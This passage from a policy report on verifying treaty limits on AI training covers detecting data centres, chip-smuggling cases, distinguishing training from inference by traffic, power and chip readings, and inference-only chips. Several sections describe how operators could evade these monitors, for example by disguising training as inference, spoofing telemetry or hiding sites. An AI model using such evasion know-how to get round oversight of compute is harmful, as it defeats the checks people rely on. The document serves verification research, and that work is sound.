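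Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. At 10 megawatts, this steady demand stands out to the power company, but it does not prove that the site runs AI. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some far larger than 10 megawatts. A steady one-megawatt load could be a cold store or a large hotel. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. Power records are still useful alongside pictures, because a building that looks normal may have an abnormal electricity bill.

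Two other methods are little help in finding small sites. Intelligence agencies could look for the data traffic of a training run, but most of it stays inside the cluster, and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, even underground, but they have to be close to the site. This makes them useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole country.

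The main experimental evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

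Four missed sites are too few to show where detection stops working. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. The detection rate leaves out false alarms, which could be a serious problem in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

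Even so, the estimate greatly affects the choice of threshold. A violator would need about 80,000 H100s to break a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within a year, and an undisguised site of that size is easy to see. Breaking a ban at 10<sup>26</sup> would take 8,000, which is near the edge of what Clymer's program could find. The number falls to 800 at 10<sup>25</sup> and to 80 at 10<sup>24</sup>, where the MIRI draft sets its ban. At these two levels, governments could not rely on satellites and would need a nearly complete register.

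### Hiding a large site on purpose

These estimates assume that the operator has not tried to hide the chips. A government that wanted to break an agreement would have strong reason to put its chips underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide, and describe the whole estimate as very uncertain.

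*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more optimistic, arguing that states could probably find every relevant data centre as long as training a frontier model takes more than 100,000 chips. A mountain might hide the building, but the site would still need a lot of electricity. Overhead power lines would be visible, and burying them would be slow, expensive and hard to conceal.

The operator could instead generate power on site, which raises the problem of fuel. The same source takes the example of Cheyenne Mountain, an American military complex that has diesel generators and could probably power around 10,000 advanced AI chips. It estimates that they would need about one tanker of diesel a day, and that 200,000 chips would need 20. A rough check gives a similar answer:

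- Electricity per day at 10 MW: 10 MW × 24 hours = 240,000 kilowatt-hours.
- Diesel at about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre: 240,000 ÷ 4 = 60,000 litres, or one to two tankers.

Twenty tankers a day at a remote mountain would attract attention, but one or two might not, particularly at a military base that already receives deliveries. Fuel deliveries are therefore a good clue to a site of 100,000 chips or more, but a much weaker one at 10,000. The optimistic argument also doesn't cover the treaty its proponents want, which would forbid training runs that are possible with far fewer chips.

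Chips could also be hidden on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Existing submarine cables could supply the power, since they carry several times the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and cold water makes cooling easier than on land. The heat would probably not show at the surface except in calm, shallow water.

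Repairs are the main difficulty with training a large model underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. On land, technicians can reconnect a cable or clean an optical fibre by hand, but underwater, operators normally have to lift a sealed capsule to the surface. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but the run would take much longer and cost much more.

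Building an undersea data center would also leave traces. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same kind of skill as making large pressure-resistant capsules. The world has around 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 of them suitable for power cables, and anyone can track them by their radio transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely hide its chips underground or in a disguised building on land.

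### How smuggled chips escaped the records

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so there is some evidence of how well governments can track chips when buyers want to avoid the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). This would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

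The estimate combines two calculations. For the first, analysts added up cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because courts have not yet tested many of the allegations, then raised it to 530,000, assuming that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by each dealer's likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because both calculations depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed. The share of smuggling that comes to light, for example, could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

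In an earlier study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

Court cases show how smugglers got chips past export controls. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment says that his paperwork named buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, where no licence was needed, and that freight companies then sent the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. If each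 server had the usual eight chips, the order contained 216, enough to finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four and a half months.

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including one of the company's founders, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). The founder has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, though other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of all the chips went there.

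EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a case in which auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say that these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. Before a US government inspection that December, people involved in the scheme allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to other machines. One of the accused, a Taiwanese broker named Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026.

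Counting boxes and labels would not have exposed either trick. Inspectors would have done better to switch on a random selection of servers and check each chip's identity using its internal key. This check would not catch someone who had extracted the keys, but extracting them takes far more skill than moving a label.

A register would make it routine to compare sales with installed hardware, which can also reveal a problem. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026, more than two years after authorities began investigating, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

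Enforcement has become stricter. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the breakup of a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. By December 2026, the five American prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed had 14 defendants. Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine more people over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 74 of those servers allegedly reached China.

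The US rule of November 2026 also addresses the usual route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. With this data, officials could check whether the imported chips are running in the country.

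Smuggling may be less of a problem under a treaty than it is under export controls. One country imposed the controls on another, and selling the chips is legal once they are inside China. If China joined an agreement, its own police and customs officers could act against the dealers. However, a government that secretly wanted to break the agreement could do more than any smuggler to hide chips. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may have no formal records, so inspectors who rely on paperwork to find existing chips would miss them. He also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

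### Servers that only run models

Access controls have to deal with much smaller machines. Two servers with 16 H100s between them can run a leading open model, and satellite detection already starts to become unreliable at 625 times that size. The servers draw about 23 kilowatts and give off about as much heat as a domestic gas boiler, which an ordinary server-room air conditioner can remove. Even the much larger 100-chip data centre in a container has no distinctive features from the outside.

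Even a large automated research project may be hard to spot. The 960 H100s estimated earlier for 30,000 copies of a model would draw about one megawatt, and their cooling would look like a supermarket's. The chips needed for the project's experiments might make it more visible, unless the operator put them in separate buildings.

A government that wanted to control private copies through hardware would therefore depend almost entirely on the register, which would have to be far more complete than one for a training limit. If the government lost track of 1% of the 20.2 million chips, the missing 202,000 would be enough for at most two clusters of 100,000, and gathering that many in one place would be difficult and conspicuous. The same chips would be enough for more than 12,000 machines that could each run a leading open model, and their owners would not have to gather them in one place. Dealers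 in China already sell chips in suitable quantities. One told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the smallest case in Epoch AI's list involves a student with six chips.

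## Checking that a known data centre is not training

If a treaty bans large training runs but lets people run existing models, inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. The same hardware can do either job, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. Inspectors can look for physical differences between the two kinds of work, check the operator's records, or make training impractical at that site.

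### How training and running differ

When a chip runs a language model, it passes text through the network's layers to produce the next token. This is a *forward pass*. Training adds two phases. In the *backward pass*, the chip calculates each weight's *gradient*, which is how a change in that weight would affect the error. In the *optimiser update*, the chip uses the gradients to change the weights.

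The clearest physical difference is in how much the chips communicate. In a large run, many groups of chips each train a copy of the model on different data, and they combine their gradients after every step so that the copies stay identical. Groups that only serve users have nothing to tell one another. They just receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart estimated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s, with a training step every 6.2 seconds:

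- Training: 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds = about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
- Running: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication between groups.

Memory use also differs, because training has to store gradients and running averages as well as the weights.

Training and text generation also differ in power draw. A chip that is generating text usually does fewer operations per second than one that is training. It does more when it reads a long prompt, so its power draw varies with users' requests. Training repeats the same three phases, so its power draw has a regular rhythm. Power draw often dips briefly during the optimiser update, because memory speed limits that phase.

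An operator who controls the software can blur some of these differences, for example by training more slowly. The methods below vary in how much this would burden the operator and how much an honest operator has to reveal. The last column gives Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates, from November 2024, of how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | What inspectors observe | What the owner exposes | Development time |
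|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chip-hours | A register of jobs, compared with total chip time | How much computing goes to each activity | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of work | Code, data and saved weights, inside a guarded machine | Everything, if the machine leaks | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor traffic | Data passing between chips | Possibly weights and user data | 2–5 years |
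| Bandwidth limits | Cables, switches and the grouping of chips | Almost nothing about the models | Under 2 years |
| Power signatures | Power draw, compared with an approved baseline | Timing of the work, and code while inspectors take the baseline | Under 2 years |
| Security features in new chips | Signed records of code and data | Everything, if someone breaks the security | 2–5 years |
| Inspectors who read the code | Code and equipment | The most of any method | Little or none |
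| Switching off | Whether the chips have power | Nothing about the models | Under 1 year |

### Accounting for chip-hours

In the accounting approach, the operator keeps a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors use the other methods to confirm as many entries as they can, then add up the chip time they couldn't confirm. The operator passes if that total is too small for a forbidden training run.

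The threshold determines how complete the register must be. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours on H100s. That is about 8% of the 876 million chip-hours that a site with 100,000 H100s has in a year.

| Training run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.08% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 6.9 million | 0.8% |
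| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 69 million | 8% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 694 million | 79% |

If inspectors could confirm 95% of the chip-hours at this site, they could enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP there, but not one of 10<sup>25</sup>. To enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, they would have to confirm more than 99.9%. Training with 8-bit numbers makes enforcement harder still because it halves the chip-hours needed. Unconfirmed hours at several sites could also add up to a single run.

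Existing proposals address the easier end of this range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, six times the MIRI limit. The paper warns that smaller uses could fall within the margin of error of external sensors.

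Some of that error comes from ordinary engineering. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this saves memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference may be repeated work or a second run. Inspectors can estimate how long the declared job should have taken and how much power it should have used, and ask about any job that took longer or used more power than expected. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make those estimates for every model and cluster.

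### Re-running a sample of the work

Accounting depends on the entries in the register being true. Shavit's 2023 scheme checks them by repeating small parts of a run, and later papers have developed the idea:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves the weights and records the code, the data and the random numbers used.
2. Inspectors choose a few segments of the run at random.
3. A separate machine starts from the saved weights at the beginning of each segment and repeats the training steps.
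4. The inspectors compare the new weights with those that the operator saved at the end of the segment.

The separate machine can be far smaller than the original cluster because it repeats so little of the work. How much it must repeat depends on the threshold. Suppose a false entry always fails the check. If 8% of the declared work is false, a random sample of 50 segments has a 98% chance of including a false one. If only 0.08% is false, the chance falls to 4%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,700 segments to raise it to 95%.

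The operator has to put its most valuable secrets into this machine, so both sides must trust it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspectors supply, guard and operate the chips while the operator controls everything that leaves the room, so that only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. Each side would still worry about hidden weaknesses in the hardware. Scher and Thiergart think a machine that rival states both trust might take years of collaboration to build.

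The method can also confirm that a data centre is running inference, but the same model may give slightly different results on different hardware, and the operator would have to store users' requests. A dishonest operator might be able to submit results that pass the check without having done the declared work. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch this, but have not shown that the tests would work against a determined state.

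Re-running cannot find a job that the operator never declared. Inspectors would have to detect it through missing chip-hours or physical measurements.

### Measuring traffic between chips

Training requires much more communication between chips than running a trained model does, so inspectors could attach devices to the cables to record a random sample of the data that chips exchange. They would then compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Recording only the volume of traffic would reveal little confidential information, but the operator could disguise the volume more easily than the contents. Recording the contents would give better evidence but could expose gradients, model weights or customers' text. If the operator encrypts the traffic, inspectors would also need the key.

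The two sides would have to agree on the design of every recording device and check samples for hidden functions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that recording all the traffic would mean redesigning the equipment that links the chips, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Devices further from the chips could be added sooner but would record only part of the traffic.

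A more ambitious version puts a secure processor beside each AI chip in a box that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record activity or decide which other chips the AI chip may contact. Scher and Thiergart think one such design might be ready to fit to existing chips within two years. It would have to be fitted to millions of chips.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups

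Inspectors don't need to read the traffic if it is too slow for training. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, a data centre connects its chips in groups of 128. Chips within a group communicate at full speed, but each group's outside connection carries only one megabit per second. Inspectors would use cameras and physical inspections to confirm that the approved equipment is in place and that nobody has added another link. Each group might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals. The owner does not have to show anyone its code, data or weights.

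The limit is just above the 85 kilobytes per second that the example needs for serving users. Its effect on training depends on methods that reduce communication. In small experiments, researchers have trained groups of chips separately for 100 steps or more between exchanges. Others have compressed gradients by a factor of more than 100. Scher and Thiergart assume that both savings would work together at full scale:

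- Data per exchange: about 8.1 gigabytes.
- Computing time between exchanges: 100 × 6.2 seconds, or about ten minutes.
- Time to send the data at the limit: 8.1 gigabytes ÷ 125 kilobytes per second = about 18 hours.

Training would still be about 100 times slower than without the limit. Splitting the model's layers between groups would not avoid this slowdown either. By the same paper's estimate, such a run would process text about 2,000 times more slowly than Meta did when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, even with strong compression.

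This is a large margin for a method that reveals so little, but the method protects high thresholds much better than low ones. A group of 128 H100s can train without communicating with any other group, and at 40% utilisation it performs about 5.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. At that rate it would take about six years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10<sup>24</sup> and 23 days to reach 10<sup>23</sup>, the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans further training of existing models. A treaty with limits that low would need smaller groups, which serve large models less efficiently, or an additional check inside each group.

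The limit also hinders permitted work, and it may be too strict for models that produce images or video. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at the permitted speed would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. They don't say how inspectors would stop the operator from exchanging gradients during those periods. They also stress that their figures are only illustrative and that the limit would have to change as training methods improve.

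### Recognising training from power and chip readings

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a program can recognise training without seeing the code. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once per second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. Then, for five rounds, they alternated between designing ways to disguise training and improving the detector.

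Across all the recordings, the detector told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When tested on a type of disguise it had not seen before, it averaged 92.2%, and it fell below 90% on five of the 20 types. On the hardest cases, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. It did better when training used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of those runs. This is encouraging because a large run has to use many chips, but the largest test used only eight.

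Software on the operator's machine collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could replace them with readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem by clamping their own current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. The sensor took ten million measurements per second. Their detector used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

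They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For each disguise, they trained the detector on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights, a method called *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). The detector caught this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the optimiser update raised the figure to at least 98%. But the researchers wrote that rule to catch this disguise, and an operator could respond with a new disguise.

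In these tests, disguising training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%, so a five-month run would take between seven and 16 months on the same chips. A company might find this too expensive. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state determined to break a treaty could accept a run that took twice as long, so they do not count on the delay to deter such a state.

False alarms matter as much as missed runs at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's detector misclassified about 3% of non-training work as training. If inspectors checked 100,000 chips that were all serving users, they would get about 3,000 false alarms. They could reduce this number by combining readings from many chips over a longer time, unless the same unusual but legitimate job caused all the errors.

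Metering a whole site's power would require less access than putting a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches a data centre's total power draw for the slowly changing rhythm of one large training run among smaller jobs. Its data comes from a mathematical model, so the method still needs testing at a real data centre, where other equipment may produce similar rhythms.

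Scher and Thiergart would strengthen all such detectors by letting inspectors read the code once. While the inspectors watch, the operator runs its usual models and the sensors record a baseline. The inspectors need to see the code again only if later readings depart from that baseline. An operator trying to hide training would then have to make it look like a specific approved job instead of inference in general.

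Even a perfect classifier could show only whether a data centre is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this kind of monitoring as a supplement, because power draw cannot show which model a chip is running or whether a permitted training run stayed below its limit.

### Records signed by the chip

A chip could itself provide a record of the code and data it uses. With *secure boot*, the chip starts only with approved system software, which could keep this record and sign it with a secret key. With *confidential computing*, an inspector can test a secret model on the chip without seeing the model or showing the test to the model's owner. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this in a pilot project.

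Features built into the chips would give inspectors more precise information than any outside sensor, but a treaty between rivals would need much stronger security than current chips have. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. A state would also own the chips, so it could take its time looking for weaknesses. Designers cannot repair some faults after a chip leaves the factory, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

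### Inspectors on site and switching off

People can do much of this work before the technology is ready. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance, cites this as the precedent for placing permanent auditors inside AI companies.

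An inspector who can read all the code on a cluster needs no new sensors to recognise a training run, but would also see the methods that give a company or country its lead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site with restricted communication to their home country, since AI secrets may become outdated within months or a couple of years. Scher suggests having an AI system review the code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would then have to make sure the system reviewed the right code and that nobody had manipulated it.

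Staff are another source of evidence. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. Whistleblower schemes and interviews rely on how hard it is to keep so many people silent. But a state could involve fewer people and watch them closely, and even fewer will be needed if AI systems take over more of the work.

The MIRI draft's last resort is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm this from the power supply and perhaps from thermal images, without learning anything about the models. They also need to check backup generators. Switching the chips off also ends every permitted use of the site, including any hospital or bank software running there, so it works better as an emergency measure than a permanent one.

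### Reinforcement learning

The methods so far assume that a chip is either training or running a model. A reinforcement-learning run does both, because the model has to make many attempts at a task between updates to its weights. The rule of thumb of two FLOP per weight to generate a token and six to train on it gives a rough idea of how the work divides. With 10% utilisation for generating and 40% for training, the chip time per token is in this proportion:

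- Generating: 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.
- Training: 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15.

Generating attempts therefore takes 57% of the chip-hours. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, that share rises to 84%.

A developer can also assign the two jobs to different chips. The chips that generate the attempts never do a backward pass, so a detector would correctly classify them as running a model, even though their output goes into a training run. We can learn little about this case from the 2026 power experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and each of their ordinary training recordings contained a complete optimiser update. If updates are minutes apart, most five-second recordings will not contain one.

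Bandwidth limits also become less effective. Scher and Thiergart warn that weight updates may become a small part of the computation used in training, with most of it going to generating text for other models to learn from. The limit lets this text through like any other. The chips that generate it will sometimes need a copy of the updated weights. Sending that copy at one megabit per second would be very slow, but the operator could send it during the periods of fast connection that the proposal allows for loading models.

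Even under a treaty that counts all of this as training, as the MIRI draft does, inspectors have to connect the attempts on one group of chips with the updates on another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would have operators declare the inputs and outputs of large-scale inference as well as their training data, so that a guarded machine could look for text that appears in both. This would involve storing a huge number of users' conversations, and it would fail if the operator altered the text enough to prevent a match.

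Scher's catalogue includes three other options for inspectors: monitoring what people ask models to do, reviewing the data used in training, and restricting chips to approved models. Restricting chips seems the most direct, because every update produces a new model that is not on the approved list, but it depends on secure hardware that does not yet exist at scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses secure processors that could prove certain operations did not take place, but describes that work as at an early design stage.

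Compute allocation disclosures focus on the purpose of the work and show how much of it serves outside customers. That may be easier to check than whether each answer later became training data, since inspectors can look at customers' contracts and payments. For now, inspectors who want to limit reinforcement learning have to rely on the operator's records and staff much more than they would for pre-training, which sensors are more likely to recognise.

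### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

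In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this episode to discuss a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. He points out that no scientist had calculated that either three or seven inspections would be enough. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and inspections that reduced doubt also created opportunities for spying.

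He argues that these problems would reinforce each other in AI. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the same tools that detect a forbidden run can extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and a rival could store them and analyse them later with better tools.

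Technical uncertainty would also give opponents arguments. During the nuclear test-ban debates, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters of a ban stressed how hard this would be, while opponents treated the possibility as proof that nobody could verify the ban. Opponents of limits on AI training could use an untested method of disguising a training run in the same way.

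Daley's argument applies most strongly to re-running and to inspectors who read code. It applies less to bandwidth limits, which provide considerable assurance about large runs while revealing little beyond the number of chips and how they are connected. Inspectors can leave some chip time at a large site unconfirmed if the training limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but almost none if it is 10<sup>24</sup>, which pushes them towards the most intrusive methods.

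To slow the cycle, Daley wants designers to separate the compliance result from any other information the equipment could collect, and to let the inspected country check what information left the site. He also wants both sides to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear testing, but took two decades, which he considers far too long for AI. None of these measures would persuade a country that expected a lasting advantage from reaching more powerful AI first. Daley assumes, but does not try to show, that both countries value early warning.

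The warning also has to arrive before the run finishes. A site the size of Colossus 2 could finish a run like Grok 4's within days, and the operator could then copy the weights. A monthly audit there might not find the violation until weeks after the model was trained. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout each run, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious results.

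## Making chips that run models but cannot train them

Inspectors have to watch data centres closely because ordinary AI chips can both run and train models. A *hardwired pause* would gradually replace these chips with ones that can only run models. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed it in a working paper in October 2026. Two of them, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. They and the economist Barry Eichengreen answered some objections in an op-ed, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), which Mint published in English.

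The plan has five steps:

1. Governments stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. So few companies supply the factories that a handful of governments could enforce this.
2. The factories make *inference-only chips* instead. These run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new frontier models.
3. Governments register the chips that can already train, and check that nobody uses them for it.
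4. As the supply of inference-only chips grows, governments phase out the old ones.
5. The pause lasts for perhaps ten years, or longer if training methods improve slowly.

People could keep using existing models throughout. Some training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for declared, transparent research.

### What training needs that running does not

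Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*. Training repeats this step and adds three more. In the table, *e* is the error at the layer's output and *s* is a small step size.

| Calculation | Formula | Needed to run a model | Needed to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's output | *Wx* | Yes | Yes |
| The error passed back to the previous layer | *W*<sup>T</sup>*e* | No | Yes |
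| The gradient, *G*, for all the weights | *ex*<sup>T</sup> | No | Yes |
| The new weights | *W* − *sG* | No | Yes |

The first three calculations each take about two FLOP per weight per token, which gives the rule of thumb that training takes six.

A designer cannot prevent training just by leaving out the circuits for the extra steps it requires, because those steps are ordinary multiplications and additions. Computing the gradient requires multiplying two sets of freshly computed numbers. Running a model requires the same kind of product in *attention*, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these products do not involve stored weights.

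The designer can restrict the chip's memory and links to other chips instead of its arithmetic. A chip might have too little memory for gradients, links too slow to combine them with those of other chips, or no way to write its results into the memory that holds the weights. Low precision can also hinder training. A weight stored as an 8-bit whole number has 256 possible values. If these cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and a correction of 0.0001 is lost in rounding. Developers avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, so low precision hinders training only if the chip cannot do that efficiently.

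### From slower chips to fixed weights

Holliday describes chips that restrict the operations needed for training, and says they could also be limited to running models that have passed safety standards. The op-ed also mentions chips with one approved model built in. These designs differ in how much freedom they leave the owner.

| Design | Obstacle to training | What the owner can run | Likely way round it |
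|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arithmetic | A run needs many more chips | Any model | Buying more chips |
| Restricted memory, links or precision | Gradients and updates become very slow | Any model that fits | New training methods |
| Approved models only | New weights need an official digital signature | Models on the list | Stealing the signing key or disabling the check |
| Weights fixed in silicon | Nobody can rewrite the weights | One model | Making a different chip |

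Limiting a chip's arithmetic speed does little by itself to prevent training. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China, yet Phenomenal World (2025) describes it as extremely valuable for inference. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for an H100, so 670,000 H20s could in principle do the work of 100,000 H100s in a training run.

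Specialised chips can still be very good at inference. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), announced in 2016, was built for inference and did 30 times as much inference per watt as the graphics chips of the time, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). A year later, Google was already using a version built for training. A company that can design one kind of chip can evidently design the other, so factory inspectors would have to check every chip's design as well as count the chips.

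The Toronto startup Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its silicon. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. Conventional AI chips use roughly 90% of their energy to move data, much of it weights travelling from memory to the processor, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. In the HC1, the transistors that store the weights also do the multiplying, so the weights never move. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. AI Central found no published independent tests of these figures.

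The HC1 cannot run any other model or change the weights of the one it has. Taalas also had to compress the weights to about three bits each, which makes the answers worse. The model itself is far from the frontier. A compressed version runs, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer for hobbyists. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips:

- Chips: 1,000 billion ÷ 8 billion = 125.
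- Power: 125 × 200 watts = 25 kilowatts.

The 125 chips would use about as much power as two servers with 16 H100s between them. But they would have to pass results to one another quickly, which AI Central considers a much harder engineering problem than building the HC1. Even with fixed weights, the chips would also have to store and move the intermediate results of a long conversation.

Commercial demand for such chips is uncertain because a better model may soon replace the one built into them. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause on new models to make the chips more attractive. The hardware could then stay useful for years.

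### The years with both kinds of chip

The pause would begin before factories could supply inference-only chips in large numbers. Users might not notice a shortage at first, because the pause would free much of the computing power that developers now spend on research and training. But until the older chips, which can train models, are gone, the plan depends on the same inspections as any other ban on training.

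Fithian thinks governments could find the vast majority of the old chips using tax records and other documents. American businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to reduce their tax. This is a good reason to expect ordinary companies to appear in a register, but not smugglers or governments hiding their own chips.

Eichengreen and colleagues accept that some evasion would escape notice, but argue that a model significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. The formula for training time supports them. Take 200,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, and a run ten times the rough estimate of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for Astra:

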